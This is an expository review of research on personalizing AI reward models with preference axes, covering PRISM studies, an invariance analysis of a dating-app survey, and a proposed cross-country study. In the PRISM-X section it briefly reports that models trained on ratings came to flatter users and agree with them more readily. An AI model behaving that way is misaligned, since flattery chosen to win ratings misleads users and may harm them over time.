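A relation can be real but too weak to be useful, so Chen and colleagues predicted which of two responses a person had scored higher in a conversation that the prediction model had not seen. Their baseline was a pooled model, which treats everyone alike. It used the text features, the identity of the language model and the position on the screen, and it predicted correctly 65.8% of the time. The table shows the results of adding information about the person, or of using a more flexible pooled model instead.

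| Change to the prediction model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's liking for particular language models | +0.13 |
| Add similarity to the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Add stated priorities, matched with others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| Add the person's own feature weights | −0.02 |
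| Add stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, without personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct prediction in every 770. Only the gain from written feedback had a 95% interval entirely above zero, and the researchers did not correct the intervals for testing many sources. Improving the pooled model helped more than eight times as much as adding the best personal information.

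Using the person's own feature weights made predictions of the exact scores slightly more accurate but did not improve the predicted order of the responses. This makes sense if people differ mainly in how much they care about each feature. If Ana cares twice as much about length as Ben, we would expect a larger gap between her scores for a long and a short response, but both may still prefer the longer one.

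*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for learned axes. On PRISM, personalization lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, from the standard reward model's 0.240 to 0.224. But always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the standard model was barely better than that. The personalized model's confidence also matched its success rate much more closely, which can lower the Brier score without making more predictions correct.

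### Bringing the participants back

Predicting old scores is also different from writing new responses that people like, which Kirk and colleagues tested in PRISM-X. Among the 530 returning participants, daily use of language models had risen from 5% to 32% since the original study. They compared four models blind:

- **Base** was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without further training.
- **Pooled** was the same model trained on all PRISM participants' ratings together.
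- **Personal** also had a profile for each person, learned from that person's ratings.
- **Prompted** received a description of the person in its instructions, based on demographics alone or on a summary that also drew on their past conversations and ratings. Some participants got an 8-billion-parameter version and others a 70-billion-parameter one.

The personal model uses learned axes. Each user's profile is a set of ten weights, one for each of ten components that all users share. The weighted components form a short sequence of numbers that the model processes before the user's message. Half of the training objective uses the user's own profile and half uses a generic one, so the model also learns what users have in common.

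Each participant held four conversations, one of each of the three original kinds and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they sent the same opening message to all four models and chose the best response. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The table gives the ratings and the amounts participants said they would pay, relative to the base model.

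| Model | Chosen after the opening message | Rating out of 100 | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The remaining 1.5-point gap was statistically significant, but the two models' final rankings did not differ significantly. The prompted model did worse than no personalization, although Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and had not optimized the instructions.

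Length also explains part of these results. The two trained models wrote opening responses of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length eliminated the pooled model's advantage in the opening choice but left a small one for the personal model, so the personal model's profiles seem to contain something besides a preference for longer text.

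Choices are not always a better guide than stated priorities. Training also made the models flatter users more and agree with them more readily, and participants rated conversations with these traits higher. Few people would ask for flattery, but a system that learns only from ratings will supply it anyway. Kirk and colleagues warn that this may harm users in the long run.

Participants' stated preferences seemed stable. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. But people may readily agree with their own earlier words, and 47% edited the text when they had the chance. Participants also rated personalization based on stated preferences as more acceptable (about 76 out of 100) than personalization based on psychological characteristics such as mood or personality (about 50).

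### Simulated users follow their profiles too closely

Researchers often test preference axes on simulated users, as in the evaluations of Drift and Personalized Soups. PRISM-X shows that this can be misleading for individuals. In that study, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, values and written wishes for an AI.

The simulated users produced nearly the same overall ranking of the four models as the real participants. But they picked an individual participant's favourite model only 40% of the time when they read that person's actual conversations, and 32% of the time when they held their own, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite in only 69% of cases, so even a perfect profile could not predict every choice.

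In their own conversations, simulated users ranked the model listed first best 45% of the time and the one listed last best 7% of the time, though the order was random. They also repeated details from their profiles much more than real people did. An axis could therefore predict a simulated user's choices because the simulation follows its profile closely, even if the corresponding person would not.

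### Wrong axes, short histories or similar tastes

Wrong axes could explain some of the small gains, but not all of them. They are a good explanation for the stated priorities, which omit length and add almost nothing to predictions even when matched with other people's perceptions. But using a person's liking for particular models, which requires no named axes, improved predictions by only 0.13 points. The learned axes in PRISM-X also added little to the pooled model.

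Short histories are a more general problem. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights from two random halves of their conversations, usually about three in each. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. A separate analysis of the whole sample did find stable differences between people in five features, above all length. But in simulated data with differences of that size, the correlation for length was only 0.044. So few conversations should therefore produce low agreement even if people's tastes are stable.

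The formula for Cronbach's alpha gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. If one block of three conversations correlates 0.044 with another, reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes about 51 blocks:

51 × 0.044 / (1 + 50 × 0.044) ≈ 0.70

That is roughly 150 conversations. A daily user could have that many within months, but PRISM participants had about six conversations each. The estimate assumes that tastes stay constant and later conversations are as informative as early ones.

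People may also differ less than designers suppose. The average weight on length was 0.23 in standardized units, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, only about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. A pooled model that favours length will therefore suit most people, though some care about length more than others.

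But how much people seem to differ depends on the responses they can choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide differences when they offered responses written to express opposed values. PRISM's responses came from 21 ordinary models, some of which were better than others, so shared judgments of quality could easily outweigh personal taste. The opening message also reveals something about the person, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already use it to adapt to individuals, if people returned with the same interests and style as before.

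Short histories seem the best explanation for the failure to recover individual tastes. A pooled model works well without modeling individual tastes because users have tastes in common. Better axes would help most where a system has to start from a questionnaire, before it has any history.

### What an average can hide

Neither study compared countries or languages. Chen and colleagues repeated their test of the text features in the representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom, and γ was close to zero in both (0.07 and 0.08). But the margins of error are wide enough that the two countries could differ by half a point in either direction. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test of perceptions, where priorities had mattered. Kirk and colleagues checked whether their results varied with the topic of conversation. Of their 530 participants, 223 were born in the United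 Kingdom or the United States, three in India and one in China.

An axis could therefore improve predictions in one population even if its average gain is near zero. Suppose an axis raises accuracy by two points among people born in South Africa and has no effect for anyone else. People born in South Africa make up 6% of PRISM participants, so the average gain would be 0.12 points, about the same as the best result in the prediction table.

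Even this example is too optimistic, because it assumes that the prediction model has learned to use the axis for South Africans. Chen and colleagues estimated how priorities affect scores for all participants together. Suppose the true effect of the axis is 1 in South Africa and 0 elsewhere, and people's positions on it vary equally in both. The best single estimate is then about 0.06. Among South Africans, using 0.06 instead of 1 achieves only 1 − 0.94² ≈ 12% of the possible reduction in squared error. The axis would look almost useless even among South Africans, so reporting accuracy separately by country would not be enough to reveal its effect there.

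Opposite effects are even harder to notice. If "directness" leads people in Ana's country to choose longer responses and people in Ben's country to choose shorter ones, the effects can cancel, leaving a pooled estimate of zero. The model then gives no weight to an axis that predicts choices in both countries. Researchers can rule this out only by estimating the effect separately in each population, which is also how they would test predictive invariance.

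## Testing invariance in AI users' answers and choices

In late 2025 the dating app Fledge.Love surveyed its users about AI agents that chat with matches on a user's behalf. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) used the answers to test whether the questions worked the same way in Russian and in English. The test can be adapted to choices between responses, as a personalization system needs.

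### Seven questions in two languages

Survey respondents saw mock-ups of the agent and gave their reaction to each. Four items put them in the position of the agent's owner, and three in that of someone meeting another person's agent.

| Item | Respondent's position | Functioned differently in English? |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction to the idea | Owner | No |
| Setting the agent's tone and activity | Owner | No |
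| Your agent talks to a potential partner while you are away | Owner | No |
| Overall value, from 1 to 10 | Owner | No |
| Someone's agent replies to you | Recipient | Yes |
| Two agents look for common interests before you join | Recipient | Yes |
| People and agents share a group chat | Recipient | No |

Users received the form that matched their app's language, which gave 2,385 Russian records and only 232 English ones. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, men made up 84% of the English group and 63% of the Russian group, according to the counts that Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) published with the data for *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*.

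Most items had three to five ordered answers, so the researchers used a graded response model:

P(answer in category k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b_k))

Here θ (theta) is the person's standing on the construct. The discrimination a corresponds to a factor loading, and the threshold b_k is the standing at which half of people respond in category k or higher. The model has two constructs, willingness to use an agent and willingness to deal with other people's agents. They correlate at 0.92, but the model fits better with two constructs than with one.

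People were more interested in having their own agent than in meeting someone else's. They needed a standing of −0.38 to say "I might try it" about having their own, and 0.32 to say "I might engage" with someone else's, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. In the raw answers, 41% of people rated having an agent above meeting one, and 2% did the reverse.

To look for differential item functioning, the researchers gave one item at a time its own parameters in English and checked whether the fit improved. Chi-square improved by 15.4 with three extra parameters for the item about an agent's reply, and by 41.3 with four for the item about two agents talking. The other five items passed, but with so few English records the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

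### Two effects that cancelled out

When the researchers held all parameters equal across languages, users who took the English form seemed about as willing to deal with other people's agents as those who took the Russian form. The estimated difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.22.

They then fitted a partial invariance model with separate English parameters for the two flagged items. The lowest threshold for the item about the agent's reply was 0.47 in English and 0.31 in Russian. For the item about two agents talking, it was −0.94 in English and −1.73 in Russian. At the same level of willingness, English-form users were therefore more likely to choose an outright rejection, such as "Strange and frightening". But their estimated average willingness rose to 0.20.

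These differences can offset each other, as in the item about an agent's reply. Its discrimination in the table is 2.82, which is assumed to be the same in both languages.

| Respondent | θ | Lowest threshold | Chance of at least "I might engage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Russian-form user | 0 | 0.31 | 29% |
| English-form user with the same willingness | 0 | 0.47 | 21% |
| Average English-form user | 0.20 | 0.47 | 32% |

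Comparing only the average users, at 29% and 32%, would suggest that the groups hardly differ. Summing the raw answers would have the same problem.

Leshchikova and colleagues suggest that using an agent is a private judgment about saving time, while accepting one involves norms of politeness and authenticity, which vary more between cultures. They present this as a hypothesis, because the English rejections may sound milder or harsher than the Russian ones, and people who use the app in English may differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

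The estimate of 0.20 is also less certain than the finding that the two items differ. Once those two items are allowed to differ between languages, the comparison of willingness to deal with other people's agents depends only on the group-chat item. Leshchikova and colleagues note that the Russian version of this item had an extra answer, "Strange and frightening". If that option drew some people away from "Funny, I would participate", Russian-form users would look less willing than English-form users even if the two groups were equally willing. And if the new estimate is as imprecise as the old one, its interval only just excludes zero.

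### Which conclusions survived

Freeing the two items noticeably changed only the comparison between languages. The gap between having an agent and meeting one fell from 0.71 to 0.69, the correlation between the constructs stayed at 0.92, and the differences between women and men changed by less than 0.005.

The results are stable partly because English-form users made up only 8.5% of the complete records, which gives their parameters little influence on estimates for the whole sample. The results show that including the English answers didn't distort the findings for a mostly Russian-speaking group, but the gap could still be larger or smaller among English speakers.

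The researchers also tested whether the score could predict people's answers to the item about an agent's reply. They left that item out and scored people on the other six items and their background. Given one person who would fully engage with the agent and one who wouldn't, the score ranked them correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for background alone.

However, the outcome was another answer in the same survey. People reported their attitudes to agents they had seen only in mock-ups, and nobody chose between two responses. The survey can therefore help show whether scores are comparable between populations, but not whether they predict which response a user would pick.

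### One set of axes for every user

Many personalization methods that learn from choices give user u's reward for response y to request x as

r_u(x, y) = w(u)·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_K φ_K

The function φ (phi) gives the response's position on each of K axes, and w(u) holds the user's weights. This is the weighted sum used with fixed axes, except that the method estimates φ from people's choices.

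Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, first learn φ from many users' choices. For a new user, they keep φ unchanged and estimate only the weights. This takes 10 to 20 comparisons, because the program picks each pair of responses to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a similar method, but their weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

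*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible model. One neural network turns a few of the user's comparisons into a list of numbers, and another uses that list to score responses. Both networks are the same for all users.

The axes don't have to come from preferences. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) take φ from existing models that turn text or images into numbers, and estimate only the weights. If such a model represents Hindi text less precisely than English text, the axes will be less accurate for Hindi speakers even before anyone makes a choice.

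In all four methods, two users who have made the same choices between the same responses get the same predictions, wherever they live. Treating them alike is correct only if a user's country adds no information about their choices once the weights are known, which is Meredith's definition of measurement invariance applied to choices.

The parallel with the factor model is close. Each request with two responses, A and B, acts as an item. For a user in country g, the margin between the two rewards is

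margin = τ_g + w(u)·[φ_g(A) − φ_g(B)]

The user's weights take the place of the construct, and the difference between the responses' positions takes the place of the loading. The intercept τ_g is a preference for A over B that people in the country share and that the axes don't explain. The methods above fit one φ for everyone, which assumes equal loadings, and leave out τ_g, which assumes that all the intercepts are zero, but they don't test either assumption.

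Choices between two options don't reveal the scale of the rewards, as Poddar and colleagues point out. Someone with strong preferences who clicks carelessly can make the same choices as someone with mild preferences who clicks carefully. If people in one country answer in a hurry, their estimated weights will shrink, and they will seem to care less about everything. Researchers can detect this by repeating some pairs and checking how often people change their answers.

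### Equal scores and opposite choices

Suppose a model has one axis, which its designers call "informative", and Ana and Ben both have a weight of 1 on it. In Ana's country, a response's position on the axis is 0.8 times its length plus 0.2 times its use of sources. In Ben's country, it is 0.2 times its length plus 0.8 times its use of sources. Each of them chooses between a long answer without sources (length 1, sources 0) and a short answer with sources (length 0, sources 1).

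| User | Reward of the long answer | Reward of the sourced answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 for the long answer |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 for the sourced answer |

With a margin of 0.6, Ana picks the long answer about 65% of the time, and Ben picks the sourced answer just as often.

A model that fits one axis to equal amounts of data from both countries will weight length and sources at about 0.5 each. It will predict a tie for both users, and the axis will look useless for this choice. If 90% of the data come from Ana's country, the weights will be about 0.74 and 0.26. The model will then predict that Ben picks the long answer 62% of the time, but he actually picks it 35% of the time.

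The designers could fix this without a separate model for each country by replacing the one broad axis with two narrow ones, length and sources, that all users share. Ana's weights would be 0.8 for length and 0.2 for sources, Ben's would be 0.2 and 0.8, and every prediction would be right. The apparent failure of invariance would then be an ordinary difference in taste.

This makes a shared φ a weaker assumption than it first seems, since it can hold as long as there are enough axes. But each extra axis adds a weight that the system must estimate for every user. A questionnaire score for "informative" would also no longer be enough, because it wouldn't show how much of Ana's liking is for length and how much is for sources.

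### Why learned axes have no fixed direction

Choices determine the rewards, but they don't determine the axes. Take length and sources again, and define two new axes, one equal to length plus sources and the other to length minus sources. The users' weights change to match:

| User | Length | Sources | Length plus sources | Length minus sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
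| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Both versions give every response the same reward. For the long answer without sources, Ana's reward is 0.8 on the old axes and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 on the new ones. But Ana and Ben have different scores on every old axis, while on the new axes they have the same score on the first and opposite scores on the second. Because the rewards are identical, no amount of data on their choices could show which description is right.

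One can multiply φ by any invertible matrix R and the weights by its inverse, and the two cancel. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this freedom made training unstable because the weights or the positions could become very large, so they added a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty discourages stretching the axes, but rotating them doesn't change the overall size of the weights, so the direction of the axes remains arbitrary.

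Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, doesn't allow negative weights, which leaves less freedom but makes opposite tastes harder to represent. Eldagla and colleagues compared models with and without this rule on simulated users, some of whom liked what others disliked. With one axis, the model that allowed negative weights predicted 89% of choices correctly. The model with LoRe's rule predicted 51%, and needed a second axis to predict as well as the other model.

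If researchers fit a separate model in each country, rotation could make the axes point in different directions even when the countries have identical tastes. Before comparing the axes, researchers would have to rotate one country's to match the other's, as in the dictionary studies.

Even after rotation, dimensions estimated from two groups may look different although they score responses similarly. Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 users into two halves and estimated each half's shared taste as a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. The cosine between the two directions, which is calculated like the congruence coefficient, was only 0.37, although both halves came from the same population and rotating the model's axes can't change these directions. Yet the two directions' scores for responses correlated at 0.92, and they predicted the second half's choices about equally well,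 to within 0.2 percentage points.

A cosine of 0.37 between two countries would therefore be no evidence that their users want different things. Researchers should compare the models' predictions instead.

### Studies that have done part of the test

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) came close to comparing separate and shared models. It tuned each of two existing reward models on PRISM choices from one country at a time, then tested the tuned models on other users from the same country. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

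| Country | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | +9.3 | +0.6 |
| New Zealand | +6.0 | +4.1 |
| Chile | +5.5 | 0.0 |
| Canada | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| Israel | +2.9 | −0.1 |
| Australia | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| South Africa | −2.3 | −1.9 |
| Average | +3.6 | +0.3 |

If Mexican users had distinctive tastes that a general model misses, both models should have gained from learning them, but only the weaker one, OpenAssistant, did. Tuning probably taught it what PRISM participants in general like, which Tülu 3 already predicted fairly well. The main comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a model tuned on the same amount of data from a different country.

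The tuned models also have no user weights, so they can show that a country's average taste differs from the general model's, but not that its users differ from one another along other axes. Oh and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to what people in Chile or Mexico prefer in Spanish, because all the data were in English.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether a shared taste estimated from one dataset carries over to another. The direction they estimated from PRISM predicted 59.8% of English-language choices in Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released. This was worse than the original reward model without tuning, which predicted 63.6%. The direction estimated from Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. But the two datasets differ in their requests and in how the researchers produced the responses, so the poor transfer may have little to do with differences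 between the people.

Other data cover only one of the populations needed for a comparison. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) relates formatting, length and language to about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed site where people compare language models. Researchers could estimate the same relations from votes in another language, but this would compare average tastes, not test whether the preference dimensions mean the same thing in both groups.

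The closest existing data come from Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey, for which professional translators put the same 60 requests and prepared responses into each country's language. In 42 of the requests, the responses contrasted one of two pairs of opposed values, and each participant saw about 14 of these 42. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score, which treats every request as an equally good item in every country. An ordinary factor model with each request as an item could test that assumption using the same choices.

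Their public dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. Before testing invariance across languages, a researcher would have to find out how many of those requests appear in more than one language.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would start with the same requests for every population. If people in one country mostly ask about programming and people in another mostly ask about travel, a difference in topics could be mistaken for a difference in preference dimensions. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that "concise" has a similar meaning across topics but a different emphasis. In computer science, it often refers to brief code.

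The responses have to differ on the axis in question, which ordinary sampling from language models seldom ensures. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a single model for four responses with diverse values. Small differences between responses also make choices hard to predict. Chen and colleagues estimated feature weights from first responses in PRISM conversations. When participants compared two responses from the same model later in a conversation, these weights predicted their choice only 54.8% of the time.

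Each axis needs several kinds of pairs. For "informative", one pair could differ only in length, another only in sources, and others in examples or definitions. People in each country should write some of the responses, to show what they would call informative, and translators should then translate these into the other languages. Otherwise the study could find only the aspects of the axis that its designers had in mind. Participants would also respond to several statements about the axis in their own language and explain a few of their answers.

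A clumsy translation can still distort results by making a long response less appealing. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning bilingual people to one language or the other, so that any difference between the two groups would come from the language rather than the people. The same check would have helped with the dating survey, which did not separate the effects of language and population.

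The researchers would fit four models to the choices:

| Model | What can differ between countries | What can differ between people in a country |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One reward for everyone | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. One reward per country | Average taste | Nothing |
| 3. Shared axes | Average taste | Weights on the shared axes |
| 4. Separate axes | Average taste and the axes | Weights on the country's own axes |

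Researchers can test for equal loadings by checking whether separate axes (model 4) predict new choices better than shared ones (model 3). Both models allow each country its own average taste, so a nationwide liking for lists wouldn't count as a difference in axes. The new choices should involve new requests, so that memorized responses can't improve the predictions. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with different numbers of axes, since a difference that appears with one axis may disappear with two.

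Model 4 is at a disadvantage because it must estimate each country's axes from that country's data alone. A fairer comparison would estimate one set of axes from people in Ana's country and another from the same number of people in Ben's. It would then estimate Ben's weights on each set from the same choices and test which set better predicts his remaining choices. Rotating the axes doesn't matter in this comparison because it uses only predictions.

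The study could be of ordinary size. Suppose 1,000 people in each country make 60 choices each, slightly fewer than the median of 67 in Community Alignment, and the researchers set aside ten per person for testing, or 10,000 per country. If two models' predictions differ on a tenth of these test choices, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.1/10,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points. A one-point difference would then be clear, although the true error would be somewhat larger because choices from the same person aren't fully independent.

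A finding of no difference would mean little unless the analysis could have detected one. The researchers could check this by simulating choices in which "informative" has the weights from the example, 0.8 and 0.2 in one country and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. Eldagla and colleagues similarly planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so their method could detect such differences with as little data as PRISM has.

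They also found an error in the published code for LoRe that could ruin such a study. The code formatted preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognize the preferred response from the punctuation. Accuracy was about 98% with the error and about 59% once it was corrected. In a comparison of countries, the same error would make the axes look perfectly invariant, because brackets would mark the rejected response in every country.

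The last step is to leave out one country. The researchers would learn the axes from the other countries, estimate weights for each person in the omitted country from about 20 choices, and predict that person's remaining choices. Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues designed their methods to handle new users this way, but a new country is a harder case because its people may differ from one another in ways that were rare in the training data. If the axes from other countries predict as well as axes learned locally, a developer entering that country needs only a short set of choices from each user. Otherwise, the developer first needs to collect enough choices from people there to learn new axes.
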